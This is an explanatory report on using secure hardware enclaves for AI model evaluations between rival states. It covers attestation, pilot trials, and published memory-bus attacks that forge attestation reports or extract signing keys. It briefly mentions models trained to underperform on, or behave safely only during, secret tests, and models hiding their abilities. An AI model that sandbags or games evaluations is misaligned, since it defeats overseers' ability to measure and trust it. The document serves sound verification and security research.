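# Whose secure hardware rival states would accept for evaluating each other's AI models

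## What a shared enclave does and why its hardware must be trusted

An AI evaluation tests how a trained model behaves, such as how much it helps someone build a weapon or how well it breaks into computer networks. When rival states evaluate each other's models, the state whose laboratory built the model does not want to hand over its weights, the numbers that training produces, because anyone who has them can run the model. The state that wrote the test also wants to keep its questions secret. A shared verification enclave is a proposed way to protect both the weights and the questions. It is a sealed computing environment that takes in one state's model and the other's tests, runs the tests, and releases only a result in a form both states agreed on in advance.

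The enclave's seal depends on circuits and secret keys that a chip company builds in during manufacture. The AI chips with the most developed protection of this kind come from US companies, especially Nvidia. A state that uses the enclave therefore has to trust a manufacturer as well as a rival government, and the manufacturer may have to obey that government's laws.

In a hypothetical case, a Chinese laboratory has trained a new model, and a US institute has written secret test questions on a subject such as pathogen design. Under an agreement between their governments, the model may go into wide use only if its answers stay below a fixed level of danger. The laboratory's weights and the institute's questions go into a server built from US-made chips, which outputs only "pass" or "fail". A month later, a US laboratory supplies the weights and a Chinese institute supplies the questions, but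 the chips are still American. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discusses this kind of rule, which requires a developer to test how far a model widens access to weapons of mass destruction before releasing it at scale.

Baker and colleagues call the party that has to show its compliance the prover, and the party that needs convincing the verifier. The Chinese laboratory is the prover in the first month, and the Chinese institute is the verifier in the next. Engineers use "verifier" more narrowly, as in *RFC 9334*, the internet standard on remote attestation, where it means whoever appraises a machine's evidence about itself. In a shared enclave, both the prover and the verifier have to appraise that evidence, because each is about to hand over a secret.

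The test questions need protection because a developer who knew them could train the model to underperform on exactly those tasks, or to behave safely only on them, as *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) points out. Commercial testers have a milder version of this worry. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) put private questions to a Google model inside an Nvidia chip, largely to keep the questions out of future training data.

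### A sealed region inside a processor

On an ordinary server, whoever controls the operating system or the hypervisor (the software that divides one physical machine into several virtual ones) can read everything in memory. A trusted execution environment, or TEE, is a part of a processor that isolates and encrypts a computation so that the machine's operator should not be able to read or alter it. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022) gives the standard industry definition, which requires some assurance that outsiders cannot view the data in use, change the data, or change the code.

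An enclave's protection is built into hardware because an attacker can bypass any layer of a computer's defences from the layer beneath. With the protection in the chip, users no longer have to trust the operating system's author, the cloud company or its administrators. They still have to trust the chip's maker, because the defence can't move any lower. Engineers call this bottom layer the hardware root of trust. It consists of the circuits, first boot code and secret keys on which every later security claim depends.

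A processor's TEE covers only the processor and its memory, while large AI models run on graphics processors, or GPUs. A confidential GPU is an AI accelerator that extends the protection to its own memory and links. Nvidia introduced the first commercial one with the generation of chips that includes the H100. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) explain in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* that a confidential GPU works only with a main processor that has a TEE, from Intel or AMD. The two chips encrypt the data that passes between them, and a firewall in the GPU stops the rest of the machine from reaching the protected part of its memory. The model's weights must be unencrypted in that memory because the GPU cannot compute on them otherwise, so only the chip's access controls and physical packaging protect them there.

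Speed and scale no longer count against such systems. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) still named the lack of support for several GPUs at once as the central limitation. A few months later, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reported running a model of 229 billion parameters confidentially across eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, which reduced throughput by about 3 per cent. On four chips the loss was about 1.5 per cent. Badly configured software lost 30 to 40 per cent, and training lost 10 to 13 per cent. The paper measured how much the protection slows the chips and assumed that the protection works, so its figures are not evidence of security.

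### One attestation, step by step

Neither the Chinese laboratory nor the US institute can look inside the server, so each needs evidence of what the server is running before sharing a secret with it. Attestation provides that evidence through a report, signed by a chip, that states what hardware and software is running. Nvidia has published little about how its version works. Gu and colleagues used patents, open driver code and intercepted messages between components to reconstruct how attestation works on the H100.

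The process starts in the factory, where Nvidia burns a secret number, the device identity key, into tiny fuses on the GPU. Each chip's key is unique, and nobody can change it afterwards. Only the holder of the secret key can sign with it, but anyone can check the signature using the matching public key. Nvidia issues a certificate for that public key, in effect vouching that whatever signs with the secret key is a genuine Nvidia GPU. Intel and AMD give their processors similar secrets and certificates.

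The server starts in stages, from a small program fixed in the chip's read-only memory, through firmware and the operating system, to the evaluation program itself. Each stage hashes the next before handing over control, producing a short fingerprint that would be completely different if a single character of the data changed. These fingerprints, or measurements, together record everything that started. The H100 also mixes its fused secret with the measurements of some of its firmware to derive an attestation key, the secret key that will sign its reports.

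The laboratory and the institute each send the server a nonce, a random number that they have never used before. The chip includes the nonce in its report alongside the measurements and signs the report. Without the nonce, a dishonest operator could save a good report, load different software, and then send the old report. Trask and colleagues also have the enclave create a new pair of keys when it boots and include the public key in the report. Anyone who encrypts a message with that key knows that only the software described in the report can decrypt it.

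A program then checks the H100's report. The report's signature traces back to Nvidia through a chain of five certificates, each of which authenticates the one below it, with Nvidia's own at the top. The program uses its own stored copy of the top certificate, in case the machine supplies a false one, and queries an Nvidia service to see whether Nvidia has revoked any of the others. It then fetches a list of approved measurements from another Nvidia service and compares them with the 64 records in the report. In the arrangement that Gu and colleagues studied, this program runs inside the main processor's TEE. Each of the two distant parties checks the main processor's report in much the same way on its own computer, and neither has to accept the other's verdict.

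The two sides send the weights and the questions, encrypted for the enclave, only after every value matches. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, warns that loading the weights before the machine has proved itself leaves secrets, for a time, on hardware that no outsider has confirmed. Once the weights and questions are loaded, the evaluation program, which both sides have already examined, runs the test and signs the result. A bare pass or fail carries so little information that the institute could hardly use its questions to extract the weights.

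Much of that sequence depends on trusting the vendor. Nvidia says which keys belong to real chips, which certificates are still valid, and what correct firmware looks like. Anyone able to misuse the vendor's signing keys could produce a report that passes every check for a machine that does not exist.

### What a valid report leaves open

Attestation shows what software started, but not whether that software does what its readers think it does. Trask and colleagues give the example of an enclave that runs a remote-login service. Its attestation report would be accurate, but an administrator could still log in afterwards and change the code. Gloria Z notes that start-up options and feature switches can also change a program's behaviour without changing its fingerprint, and cites an audit by the security firm Trail of Bits that found weaknesses in what WhatsApp's private AI system left out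 of its measurements.

Two hostile states can in principle deal with much of this, because both can read source code. If the software always compiles to the same binary, each side can compile it independently, compute the expected hashes and compare them with the report. If one side's code is secret, Trask and colleagues propose letting that side redact passages, provided the enclave confirms that the redacted parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out.

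The method stops working near the bottom of the trusted computing base, which is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for the security claim to hold. The processor's microcode and the firmware of its security controller are closed, and no outsider can rebuild them. Trask and colleagues accept that users have to trust Intel or AMD for this layer. They are partly reassured that it is identical for every customer, so a cloud operator cannot tamper with it to target one victim. This is less reassuring for a treaty, because a function hidden in every chip could lie idle until something triggered it, and a vendor might well know which chips were going into the treaty machine.

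Nvidia's part of the base is no easier to inspect. Gu and colleagues read the H100's control registers, small storage cells that govern how the chip operates, as an attacker on the host machine could. With confidential mode on, almost all of the roughly four million positions they read returned zero, but 1,042 still returned other values. They could not determine what all of these were for, because Nvidia does not publish the specification, and they asked the company to explain.

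A report also covers only the machine that signed it. It does not identify the machine's operator, as *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025) observes, so a remote user cannot judge from it how likely a physical attack is. Gloria Z points out that the same server could be running a second virtual machine with a different model and no monitoring. In the running case, the Chinese laboratory's simplest fraud would be to submit an older, weaker model, which would pass without any tampering with the enclave, and run the dangerous one in another building. Even a perfect enclave could only test the declared model, which Baker and colleagues treat as one of four tasks. The other three are to confirm that the developer trained and used the model as declared, that the known data centres do nothing else on a large scale, and that no hidden data centres exist.

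### Leaks and forgeries

Trask and colleagues write that a dishonest computer owner can violate privacy by looking at the data, and veracity by running a different program from the one requested and sending back a false answer. Between states, whoever puts a secret into the enclave fears a leak, while whoever must act on the result fears that it was forged.

A leak of model weights can't be undone, whereas a state that suspects a forged result can ask for the test to be repeated on other hardware.

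Which side has more to fear depends on who made the chips, where the machine is and whose model is inside. The table lists the main fears about the hardware, assuming that a state can press its own chip companies for help and open up any machine on its own soil.

| Chips | Site | Model under test | Main fears of the Chinese side | Main fears of the US side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US | US | Chinese | Leak of weights; forged fail | Few |
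| US | China | Chinese | Leak of weights through a hidden function in the chip | Leak of questions and forged pass, through physical attack |
| US | US | US | Leak of questions; forged pass | Few |
| US | China | US | Leak of questions and forged pass, through a hidden function in the chip | Leak of weights, through physical attack |
| Chinese | China | Chinese | Few | Leak of questions; forged pass |

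The other combinations with Chinese chips are the same with the two countries swapped. When the chips and site belong to the same state, that state can trust the device and the other bears all the risk. This unilateral trust is easy to arrange. When the chips belong to one state and the site to the other, both bear some risk. None of the rows shows mutual trust, in which both sides rely on the same device.

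Some of the fears in the split rows are more serious than others, though. If the machine is in China, a hidden function in the chip would still need a way to get the weights out of a building whose cables the Chinese side controls. A forged pass needs no such route, because the result leaves the building anyway. Baker and colleagues take a compatible view from the verifier's side, saying that hardware needs the strictest security measures when the prover operates it and the verifier does not trust its suppliers.

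### The dishonest operator and the rival state

The site matters far more in the table than in commercial designs. In Trask and colleagues' scheme, the party that hosts the enclave gains only the ability to switch it off. The difference comes from the threat model, which is the set of attackers and attacks a designer aims to resist.

The commercial threat model is designed to protect against a dishonest cloud operator or a rogue employee of one. The Confidential Computing Consortium aims to make attacks by such people no longer "economically or logically viable", but grants that nation states may weigh those considerations differently. Its threat model excludes long or invasive physical attacks on the chip, attacks during chip manufacture, and attacks when the maker creates or installs the keys. These exclusions are sensible for a bank that rents computing power, because a cloud company that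 took its customers' processors apart would be risking its whole business for one customer's data.

The *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) from ANSSI, France's cybersecurity agency, lists four attackers: another customer on the same machine, a malicious administrator, someone with physical access, and the manufacturer or someone in its supply chain, which includes anyone with great power to coerce suppliers. Confidential computing does not protect against the last two, because vendors exclude physical attackers from their security targets and the approach assumes an honest manufacturer. ANSSI does not consider it strong enough even against a targeted attack by a hostile administrator. It advises users worried about this to choose an operator they trust or to run their own hardware under physical guard. Two rival states sharing a machine cannot both follow this advice.

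The excluded attackers are the main ones in the treaty threat model. Baker and colleagues consider a government that may coordinate chip designers, manufacturers, cloud providers and users against the verifier. Many of the computer security experts they interviewed remarked that this is far from their field's usual assumptions. A state that hosts the enclave has physical possession of it for as long as it likes and can use its best laboratories to attack it. The vendor's home state can use law or pressure to obtain keys or design files, or to have a product quietly changed. Either state could have years to prepare, since treaties take a long time to negotiate and the hardware would probably be known well beforehand.

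Ansari argues that although states can edit circuits with ion beams and probe opened chips, doing so to thousands of chips would be implausibly expensive even for them. On this view, a backdoor inserted during design or manufacture is the greater danger, because it spreads through a whole production run. Ansari is writing about monitoring large data centres, and the argument fits that case. It offers little reassurance about a shared enclave, where the attacker may need to defeat only a handful of chips. Asad and Grunseid, for example, ran a model on just eight.

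As Trask and colleagues state, the commercial case for enclaves assumes that the machine's operator and the chip's maker would have to collude to cheat the user, and that they have little reason to. If the running case's server is in the United States, this assumption fails for China, because the operator and the maker answer to the same government. If the server is in China, the two are on opposite sides and very unlikely to collude, but they may not need to. The operator might break the chip open without the maker's help, and the maker might have built in a weakness without the operator's knowledge.

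*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) discusses a related problem, a data centre that both sides would trust to re-run each other's AI workloads. According to the paper, many companies would each have to be free of suspicion, including Nvidia, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, the memory maker Micron and Intel. The paper says it is unclear what would give both states confidence in such hardware, and that finding out could take years of joint work.

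## Trials of model evaluation inside enclaves

No published trial has used an enclave to let one state evaluate a rival's model. The existing trials were run by companies, non-profit groups and the safety institutes of friendly governments, all of which were willing to trust the same American chip makers. These trials are still the best evidence on whether the procedure runs and how large a model it can handle.

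### A rehearsal with public material

In 2024 OpenMined, a non-profit that writes privacy software, tested the procedure with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (UK AISI), now called the AI Security Institute. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the test, which used no secret material. Anthropic supplied GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI had published years earlier, as a stand-in for its own unreleased models. The institute supplied five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public set of biology questions, in place of its confidential tests. Each organisation kept its material on its own servers, and the enclave was a third machine, rented from Microsoft's cloud, with an AMD processor and an Nvidia H100.

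OpenMined's software, PySyft, first gave the researcher in charge of the test a mock model and mock questions, which had the right format but invented contents. The researcher used these to write the test program, then submitted it with rules on what could go in and come out. Anthropic and the institute could each check the enclave's attestation, and each read the program and signed its approval without seeing the other's data. The real files went to the enclave only after both had signed. The enclave then ran the test, sent the result to the researcher and shut down. The researcher could see GPT-2's whole architecture, which was harmless here but would not be with a secret model.

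With everyone on one call, the rehearsal took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Moving the files, running the test and returning the result took only 1 minute and 11 seconds, and people spent the rest agreeing on what to run. The published account gives no test scores, since the aim was to find out how much effort an agreement takes. The total time is encouraging, but it is a poor guide to how long two hostile governments would need. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that the rehearsal missed the central milestone, because neither organisation had entrusted a real secret to the enclave.

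### Secret weights and secret questions

Two evaluations with real secrets followed in 2026. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced them for Google DeepMind in August, and *Double Blind Evals*, by Trask and colleagues, gave the technical details. Google supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose weights it has never published. AVERI, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, ran the first evaluation with questions from the industry consortium MLCommons. The questions came from a reserve that no model had processed and covered subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran the second with its own prompts, written to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore.

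The model ran on a single H100 beside an Intel processor in Google's cloud. Google has not said how many parameters it has, but it fitted into the chip's 80 gigabytes of memory. It was a light model, and more than a year old by the announcement. Epoch AI's *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (Jun 2025)* dates a preview version to June 2025. Trask and colleagues published no scores or costs. Their slowdown figure of under 5 per cent comes from a 2023 Nvidia article, not the pilot. They name legal agreements and code review as the main bottleneck, much as in 2024.

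AVERI encrypted the questions and decrypted the model's answers, and its staff graded the answers. Google saw neither the questions nor the answers. An enclave used under a treaty that released only a pass or fail would have to grade the answers inside, with a program both states had approved. Otherwise the testing state would receive every answer the model gave, including the dangerous ones, and could report whatever grade it liked.

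The pilot also fell short of its design in ways that matter more between rivals. The planned check on redacted code was not possible for Gemini because its code used too many of Google's private functions and rewriting it would have taken too much engineering. AVERI knowingly accepted code it could not fully inspect. The enclave's operating system is open source, but outsiders cannot rebuild an identical copy because the build process needs Google's private signing keys. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation report.

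AVERI was therefore relying on Google for part of its protection against Google. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design guide for running models in enclaves, warns about one of these weaknesses. If one party controls the build, the others can't be sure that the finished program matches the source code, even if they have read that code. The guide's preferred remedy is a build that every party can repeat. Failing that, the parties can use analysis tools to compare the finished program with its source, or run a program that an outside body has built and vouched for. A Chinese institute testing a US model would need safeguards of this kind, though AVERI could reasonably skip them with a partner it trusted.

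### Models too large for one chip

Both trials used a single GPU, but the largest models have to be split across many. The server with eight Blackwell chips that Asad and Grunseid tested encrypted traffic over NVLink, the direct connection between the GPUs, as well as traffic to and from the Intel processors.

Asad and Grunseid ran each workload on the same hardware with the protection on and then off. The largest model, Alibaba's 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, lost 11 per cent of its speed on inputs of about 4,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) and 2 per cent on inputs of 32,000.

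The slowdown has two causes. The first is that every command from the processor to a GPU passes through an encrypted channel, which adds at least 12 microseconds. In one common set-up, the software sent about 185 commands for each step of text generation, so the delay came to roughly 2.3 milliseconds per step. Software that bundles the commands removes most of this delay. The second cause is the encryption of NVLink, which reduces the link's bandwidth by between 10 and 18 per cent, depending on the kind of transfer. Software cannot remove this loss.

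Most of the NVLink slowdown occurs while the GPUs process the prompt, so it affects tests with short answers most. For a model with 229 billion parameters, the slowdown was 14 per cent when answers ran to 256 tokens and about 1 per cent at 2,048. A multiple-choice exam would therefore be slowed more than a test that asks for long written plans. Neither slowdown would be much of an obstacle to an arms-control agreement.

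Each Blackwell chip in the test had 183 gigabytes of usable memory, so eight hold nearly 1.5 terabytes. At one byte per parameter, that is enough for a model of about a trillion parameters, with memory left over for running it. Some frontier models are larger, and Trask and colleagues expect evaluations to need clusters of servers. Asad and Grunseid did not measure traffic between servers, but they explain why it is harder. With the protection on, a GPU cannot exchange data directly with the network card, so all data must go through the processors at both ends. A newer standard would bring the network card inside the protected area, but the hardware and drivers they used did not yet support it.

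A model of several hundred billion parameters can thus run confidentially today with little overhead. That size includes many frontier models but not the largest. Nobody has published a joint evaluation of a model that needs more than one GPU in which both sides have secrets to protect. The obstacle is probably organisational, since the hardware is already in commercial use. Google Cloud says Apple's private AI service runs on Google Cloud machines with the same combination of Intel and Blackwell protection.

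Evaluators may also want to look inside a model, because one that hides its abilities could pass a test that consists only of questions. Tinfoil (2026), a company that hosts enclaves, reports that the think tank Pour Demain ran a UK AISI tool for this purpose in Tinfoil's enclaves, with an overhead of 33 to 38 per cent. The design lets an auditor record a model's internal activity and steer it, within limits. That would make evaluations more thorough, but the model's owner would have to monitor a much wider channel than one that carries only a pass or fail result.

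### Tying a score to a model

An ordinary attestation report identifies the program that loads a model. The weights arrive later and leave no trace in it, so the report cannot show which model took the test. Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL\*M*, fill this gap by having the program hash everything it uses and produces. For an evaluation, they define the claim as

metric ← Eval(M, M_tok, D_te)

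where M is the model, M_tok is the tokenizer that cuts text into tokens, and D_te is the set of test questions. The program puts the hashes of all three, and of the resulting score, into a report that the processor signs, along with the GPU's own attestation. A reader can then confirm that this score came from this model on this test without seeing the weights or the questions.

The same method covers training, fine-tuning, model compression and whole chat sessions, and the resulting reports can be linked in a chain. This would help detect the simplest fraud in the running case, in which the Chinese laboratory submits an older, weaker model. If the laboratory also ran its public service in enclaves and attested its sessions, the hash of the model serving customers would have to match that of the model that passed the evaluation. Changing a single weight would break the match. A copy running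 elsewhere without attestation would still go undetected.

Claims about training need an extra step, because training programs read huge datasets from disk in random order and an ordinary hash depends on order. *PAL\*M* turns each record, together with its position in the dataset, into a number and multiplies the numbers together modulo a large prime:

MSH(S) = ∏ h(b)^(S_b)

S is the collection of records read, h(b) is the number for record b, and S_b is the number of times b occurs. The product does not depend on the order in which the program reads the records, but it changes if someone alters, drops or repeats one.

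Chantasantitam and colleagues tested this on an Intel processor and an H100 with models of up to 8 billion parameters. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, hashing added 1 to 2.5 per cent to the running time when the questions were in protected memory, and 8 to 11 per cent when they stayed on disk. Hashing the largest model's 15 gigabytes took about 27 seconds. A terabyte of weights would take half an hour at that rate, which is tolerable for a one-time test.

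They also used a program called Tamarin to check the protocol for logical flaws, and it found that the protocol met its security goals. The proof assumes that Intel's and Nvidia's hardware works as described, and it doesn't cover physical attacks.

### Whom the participants trusted

The table gives the parties whose honesty and competence each piece of work depended on.

| Work | Real secrets inside | Chip makers trusted | Others trusted | Government bodies involved |
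|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMined, UK AISI and Anthropic, 2024 | None | AMD, Nvidia | Microsoft and Nvidia, to verify attestation | UK |
| Google pilots, 2026 | Gemini's weights; AVERI's and Singapore's prompts | Intel, Nvidia | Google, for attestation, the operating system build and code that AVERI could not inspect | Singapore |
| Asad and Grunseid | None | Intel, Nvidia | None; they measured speed only | None |
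| Chantasantitam and colleagues | None | Intel, Nvidia | Whoever supplies the reference hashes | None |

All the chip makers are American. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists Britain, Singapore and the United States, but not China, as members of an international network of AI evaluation bodies. So no government in these trials had a strong reason to suspect the vendors.

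More trials of this kind would do little to reassure a government that distrusts the hardware. If Nvidia had hidden a function in the H100, or if a US agency held a copy of Intel's signing keys, the Google pilots would have produced the same valid attestation reports and plausible answers. Even ordinary mistakes can go unnoticed in a working system until someone deliberately looks for them. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports 28 problems in a service built on AMD and Nvidia enclaves, eight of them serious enough that attackers might have got around its privacy guarantees.

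Such a search covers the software around the chip, but those doing it must largely trust the chip itself. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list flaws planted in a vendor's products and theft of attestation keys among the risks that every such system inherits. They advise watching for published vulnerabilities, installing patches quickly and, for the most sensitive models, employing experts to look for unknown flaws. This is sensible for a company, but a state that suspects the vendor would also have to suspect its patches.

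A rival's willingness to risk something valuable would be a better sign of acceptance, and the trials provide limited evidence of that. In the Gemini trial, the weights never left Google's cloud, so only the evaluators had to send a secret to a machine that the other side ran. In the 2024 trial, the machine belonged to a third party, but the model was public. A Chinese laboratory that sent its weights to a server in the United States would be taking a risk that no model owner took in either trial.

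## Laboratory attacks by someone who holds the machine

A government that hosts a shared enclave can open the server at any time. Since autumn 2025, university researchers have published four attacks that depend on this kind of access. They worked on the wires between the processor and its memory, using an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and the rest of the machine. They did not open the processor or get help from its maker in any of the attacks.

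The attacks target three TEEs found in commercial servers. Intel's SGX protects a single program, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP each protect a whole virtual machine. Confidential GPUs depend on a processor with such a TEE, so the trials by OpenMined and Google relied on one.

### Four attacks on the memory wires

WireTap and Battering RAM appeared within days of each other, and both worked on servers with DDR4, an older type of memory. According to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*, a team from Georgia Tech and Purdue University recorded an SGX server's encrypted traffic, without altering it, and extracted the server's attestation key. The researchers told The Hacker News (2025) that whoever holds that key can pose as genuine SGX hardware while running the code without SGX's protection.

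Battering RAM changes memory traffic using an interposer that behaves normally until the attacker flips a switch, then redirects protected addresses to locations the attacker controls. The attacker can then corrupt encrypted memory or feed old contents back to the processor, The Hacker News (2025) reported. KU Leuven, where part of the team works, said the interposer cost less than 50 euros.

In *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026), the WireTap team extended its method to DDR5, the memory in current servers. They describe building the set-up from second-hand equipment for under $1,000, whereas earlier research had put the cost at about $170,000. They took a key from a fully updated Intel machine that let them sign any SGX or TDX report they liked. On AMD's newest server processors, they recovered signing keys from a program inside a protected virtual machine, even though AMD had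 added a feature to hide encrypted data from a hostile operator's software.

DDRop, an attack that appeared in September 2026, makes the memory discard data that the processor has just written, so the processor later reads the old contents as if they were new. In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) used it on TDX to start their own virtual machine with a backdoor and replace its recorded measurement with that of a trusted program. The processor then signed a valid report containing the false measurement. The attack does not require a stolen key, so revoking stolen keys would not stop it.

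| Attack | Processors | Memory | Access required | Equipment cost | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap, 2025 | Intel 3rd Gen Xeon (SGX) | DDR4 | Physical access to the server | Under $1,000 | SGX attestation key |
| Battering RAM, 2025 | Intel 3rd Gen Xeon (SGX); AMD (SEV-SNP) | DDR4 | Limited physical access to the motherboard; privileged control of the software | About $50 | Access to protected memory; ability to corrupt or replay it |
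| TEE.fail, 2025 | Intel 5th Gen Xeon (SGX, TDX); AMD Zen 5 (SEV-SNP) | DDR5 | Physical access; control of the operating system | Under $1,000 | Intel key that can sign any report; signing keys from an AMD virtual machine |
| DDRop, 2026 | Intel (SGX, TDX); AMD (SEV-SNP) | DDR5 | One brief visit; control of the operating system and start-up firmware | $159 in parts | On TDX, protected memory and a forged measurement; interference with AMD virtual machines |

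The costs exclude the researchers' time, which was surely worth far more than the parts. They still weaken Ansari's argument that physical attacks would cost too much. That argument was about attacks that use ion beams or open the chip, and an interposer attack requires neither. One stolen key can also make further attacks unnecessary, since Chuang and colleagues could use theirs to sign reports for any machine, including one with no protection at all.

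In the running case, if the server is in the United States and the model is Chinese, a US agency with such a key could send the Chinese laboratory a flawless attestation report and receive the weights on an ordinary computer. If the server is in China, a Chinese agency could do the same to obtain the US institute's questions, and could also sign a "pass" that no test had produced. China would not need Intel's cooperation, so American manufacture alone does not make the machine safe for the American side.

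### Why identical data gives identical ciphertext

WireTap and TEE.fail exploit the way these processors encrypt memory. The scheme takes the data P, the memory address a and a secret key K, and computes the ciphertext

C = E(K, a, P)

The encryption uses only the key, the data and the data's address, so the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext until the key changes. Cryptographers call this deterministic encryption.

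Someone who watches the wires can't decrypt the encrypted data but can see when it repeats. If an evaluation program wrote "pass" or "fail" to the same address after every question, the watcher would see the same two ciphertexts repeat, and learning the result of one question would reveal the rest. *Intel Architecture Memory Protections for Confidential Computing* (Intel, 2026) describes how an attacker can use this repetition to build a dictionary for each 16-byte block of memory. Intel promises secrecy only against attackers who see the ciphertext just once.

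This method would work poorly on a model's weights, because 16-byte blocks of them seldom repeat. Cryptographic keys are much more vulnerable. Software that signs a message works through the key in small pieces, each with few possible values, and repeats in memory can reveal each piece's value. The attacker can then use the key to obtain the weights by deception.

Battering RAM and DDRop exploit a second gap, a lack of freshness, meaning that the processor can decrypt the data it reads from memory but cannot check whether it is the latest version. Intel offers a stronger mode that stores a short check value beside each block of data, which detects many alterations. But an old block returned with its old check value still passes, and Intel's document lists no protection against physical replay in either mode. De Meulemeester and colleagues found that the stronger mode stopped them from tampering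 with someone else's virtual machine, but they could still forge the measurement of their own.

Both gaps come from a decision about memory size. Intel's earlier SGX, on personal computers, protected memory against alteration and replay. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel gave up those protections on servers to increase encrypted memory from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte. Varying the ciphertext on every write requires extra storage, and checking that each block is current requires extra work on every read. The old design would not help because a shared enclave for large models needs the larger memory.

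A software update cannot close the gaps because fixed circuits between the processor and its memory do the encryption. Intel told the TEE.fail researchers that it could not change these circuits through microcode, the low-level instructions a vendor can replace after sale. Programs inside the enclave can protect themselves a little by mixing random values into their data. Intel warns that doing this just once only makes the dictionary larger, and that a program must vary the data on every write to gain much protection. Even that would not stop DDRop, because it does not need to read anything.

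### How a forged processor report misuses a real GPU report

A confidential GPU's own attestation report is not enough to expose a fake machine. In combined attestation, the checking service collects evidence from the processor and the GPU independently, according to Intel's documentation for its Trust Authority service. This evidence shows a distant user that a genuine Intel processor and a genuine Nvidia GPU exist. To know that the two are working together in one sealed machine, the user has to rely on the program inside the processor's TEE that requested the GPU's report.

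Chuang and colleagues forged the processor's report, so they could put any program in that position. They then presented a real Nvidia report from a different computer as if it came from theirs. Two applications, a notebook for running code and a front end for a language model, passed Nvidia's attestation while running without any TEE protection.

*New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses from Nvidia, AMD and Intel*, an article reposted by Wombatech (2025), lists Nvidia's system among those that TEE.fail defeated. That is fair to the service as a whole but misleading about the chip, because the researchers extracted no key from the GPU, read none of its memory, and borrowed a genuine attestation report rather than forging one.

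Nvidia's design also avoids the weakness in the processors. Nertney (2023), in *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100*, explains that the H100 encrypts traffic on its external links with a value that changes for every message, so identical messages look different once encrypted and a replayed message fails the check. Its main memory sits in the same package as the GPU, which leaves no memory socket for an interposer. Both features make the GPU harder to attack by these methods, but TEE.fail did not test its circuits and so provides no evidence that they are secure.

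Even a perfectly secure GPU would not protect the weights if the processor's security failed. The weights first arrive in the processor's protected memory, where software decrypts them and encrypts them again for the GPU. An attacker who can read that memory, as De Meulemeester and colleagues could on TDX in its default mode, can copy the weights before they reach the GPU.

### What the vendors promise

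Intel and AMD do not dispute the results. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists the 4th and 5th Gen Xeon and the Xeon 6 among the affected platforms and repeats the company's earlier position that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announces no plans for a fix because AMD also considers these attacks out of scope. AMD took the same position earlier in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, its response to a report by researchers from the Battering RAM team.

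Nvidia's 2023 threat model is less clear-cut. Nertney lists the goal that interposers on links such as DDR memory and PCIe, which connects the GPU to the processor, "cannot leak data or code". The same document excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" and leaves Intel and AMD to protect the processor's memory. An attack with a $159 circuit board is not very sophisticated, but it targets that memory.

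These positions match the commercial threat model, in which a cloud provider guards its own buildings. They are a problem when customers use the technology because they don't trust whoever runs the building. Chuang and colleagues found several blockchain networks using it this way, letting strangers join from anywhere by presenting a valid report. A treaty between rivals would use the hardware in much the same way, but whoever held the machines would be better equipped to attack them.

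A vendor sometimes repairs a flaw it has declared out of scope. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes a physical attack on the company's security processor that falls outside its threat model, but AMD issued firmware updates for it in December 2025. Defending against the memory attacks requires new circuits. Intel's April 2026 document, published half a year after TEE.fail, still describes the same deterministic encryption.

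In November 2026, AMD announced tamper protection built into the back of the silicon in its Versal Gen 2 chips, where a laboratory might try to reach the circuits with a laser or a probe (Amir, 2026, *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips*). The Versal Gen 2 is a line of programmable chips, separate from the EPYC server processors used in enclaves. The feature shows that a large vendor will build physical defences for some customers, but a shield on the back of the chip would not stop an attack that uses an interposer on the memory wires.

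### Attacks through software alone

A machine's operator can also learn secrets without touching it. Programs share caches and other parts of the processor, so the time an operation takes can reveal which parts of memory another program has just used. This kind of leak is called a side channel.

*TDXRay* (2026), by researchers from the University of California San Diego, the German research centre CISPA and Google, examines what a malicious cloud host can still observe under TDX. The method traces a protected machine's memory accesses by page and by the much smaller units that the cache uses. The trace contains addresses but not the data itself, though a program that looks things up in a table can reveal its input through the addresses alone. In a shared enclave, the software that splits the test questions into tokens would be an obvious place to look for such a leak.

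Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) leaves the remedy to whoever writes the software inside the enclave, who should avoid memory accesses that depend on secrets. AMD gives similar advice and regards the techniques as known and out of scope. This is more hopeful than the situation with interposers, since two states could rewrite and check the evaluation program together. The work would be slow for a large AI software stack, which nobody designed to avoid such accesses.

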